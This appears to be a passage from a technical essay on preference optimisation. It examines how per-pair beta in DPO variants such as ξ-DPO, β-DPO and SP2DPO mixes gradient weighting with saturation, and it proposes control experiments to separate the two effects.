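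Varying beta at random achieved less than using the judged betas, which suggests that the judgements contain useful information. The control is imperfect, though, because the random betas average 0.165 and the judged ones may have a different average. Shuffling the judged betas among the pairs would keep their average and spread the same, and remove only the link between each pair and its beta.

### Replacing beta with a ratio

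ξ-DPO removes beta altogether. It modifies SimPO, whose loss multiplies the gap in average log-probability per token by beta and subtracts a target margin, gamma. Fan and colleagues found that the effect of gamma varied greatly with the data. They trained Pythia 2.8B with gamma at 6, 3 and 1. On low-gap data with a beta of 2, the win rate rose from 3% to 47% and then 49%. On high-gap data with a beta of 10, it stayed between 30% and 31%.

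Their loss measures the gap as a proportion. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

$$\text{LeakyReLU}\!\left(\xi-\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}\right)^2$$

Multiplying both averages by a positive constant leaves the fraction unchanged, so a beta in front of them would cancel. With averages of −0.8 and −1.2, the fraction is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones, so training pulls a pair that falls short of the target $\xi$ (xi) at full strength and hardly pulls back a pair beyond it.

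The fraction always lies between −1 and 1. The developer can compute it for every pair before training and use the results to choose $\xi$. Fan and colleagues recommend a value between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the results for low-gap data, and between the 97th and 99.9th for high-gap data. The developer still has to decide which kind of data they have, but can do so without a long series of training runs.

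The denominator gives each pair its own scale. A gap of 0.4 counts as 0.2 when the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, but only as 0.07 when they are −2.8 and −3.2. The denominator also makes the gradients on the two averages unequal. In the first example, the gradient is 1.5 times as large for the preferred response as for the rejected one, whereas in SimPO the two are equal. This may help explain why the preferred response became steadily more likely during Fan and colleagues' training run, while both responses became less likely in their comparison run with AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO.

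Fan and colleagues report that ξ-DPO achieves better benchmark results than existing methods. But ξ-DPO changes the shape of the loss, the measure of reward and the target together, so these results don't show that the varying scale caused the improvement. ξ-DPO also has no reference policy, so the results can't show whether pairs need different limits on drift from one.

### Weight and saturation

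Changing beta for one pair in ordinary DPO changes both the margin at which the pair saturates and the pair's weight in the gradient. At the start of training, a pair with a beta of 0.05 and a pair with a beta of 0.2 both have a margin of zero, so both sigmoid factors are one half and the gradient factors are 0.025 and 0.1. The second pair therefore has four times the weight of the first, or 80% of the total if the two form a batch. Adam doesn't remove this difference, because it rescales only the combined gradient.

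He and colleagues prove that per-pair betas are not equivalent to multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight, since the sigmoid factor changes as the margin grows. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show which of the two effects improves the model. Two controls would separate them. One gives each pair its own beta in the normalised loss, dividing the pair's loss by that beta, which keeps the difference in saturation and makes the starting weights equal. The other uses the same beta for every pair and multiplies the losses by fixed weights in the ratio 1 to 4. This table gives the weight of the second pair relative to the first:

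| Margin of both pairs | Ordinary DPO, betas of 0.05 and 0.2 | Normalised loss, same betas | One beta, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 4 |

In ordinary DPO, the pair with the larger beta dominates early and has less influence than the other once both margins pass about 12.

The difference in weight can also determine which of two conflicting labels the model follows. Suppose two pairs are so similar that the model must give them the same margin, but their labels disagree. If the label favouring a positive margin has a beta of 0.2 and the opposing label has a beta of 0.05, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 8.6. A developer who raised beta on the first of these pairs to hold the policy close to the reference would have moved it away. With the normalised loss, the two labels balance and the margin stays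 at zero.

On the scale reading, if annotators really were less noisy on some pairs, maximum likelihood requires both a larger beta and a larger weight for those pairs, because each of their labels carries more information. On the constraint reading, the extra weight is a side effect that the developer probably doesn't want.

The main experiments on β-DPO, ε-DPO and SP2DPO include neither control. The closest is Wu and colleagues' filtering at a fixed beta, which in effect gives the removed pairs a weight of zero. Filtering improved both models in the table, so changing the weights can help even when beta stays the same. But the rule for filtering pairs differed from the rule for setting beta, so this result can't be used to work out how much of the gain from a varying beta came from reweighting.

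A developer who distrusts some labels can keep a single beta and give those pairs a smaller weight in the loss, which makes the choice explicit. Varying beta by prompt in the normalised loss is a better way to allow more drift on some prompts than on others, because prompts with a strict limit then don't also get extra weight. Neither method is worth trying before a sweep over a single beta that extends well below 0.1. The comparison should also include a run with the same betas shuffled among the pairs.
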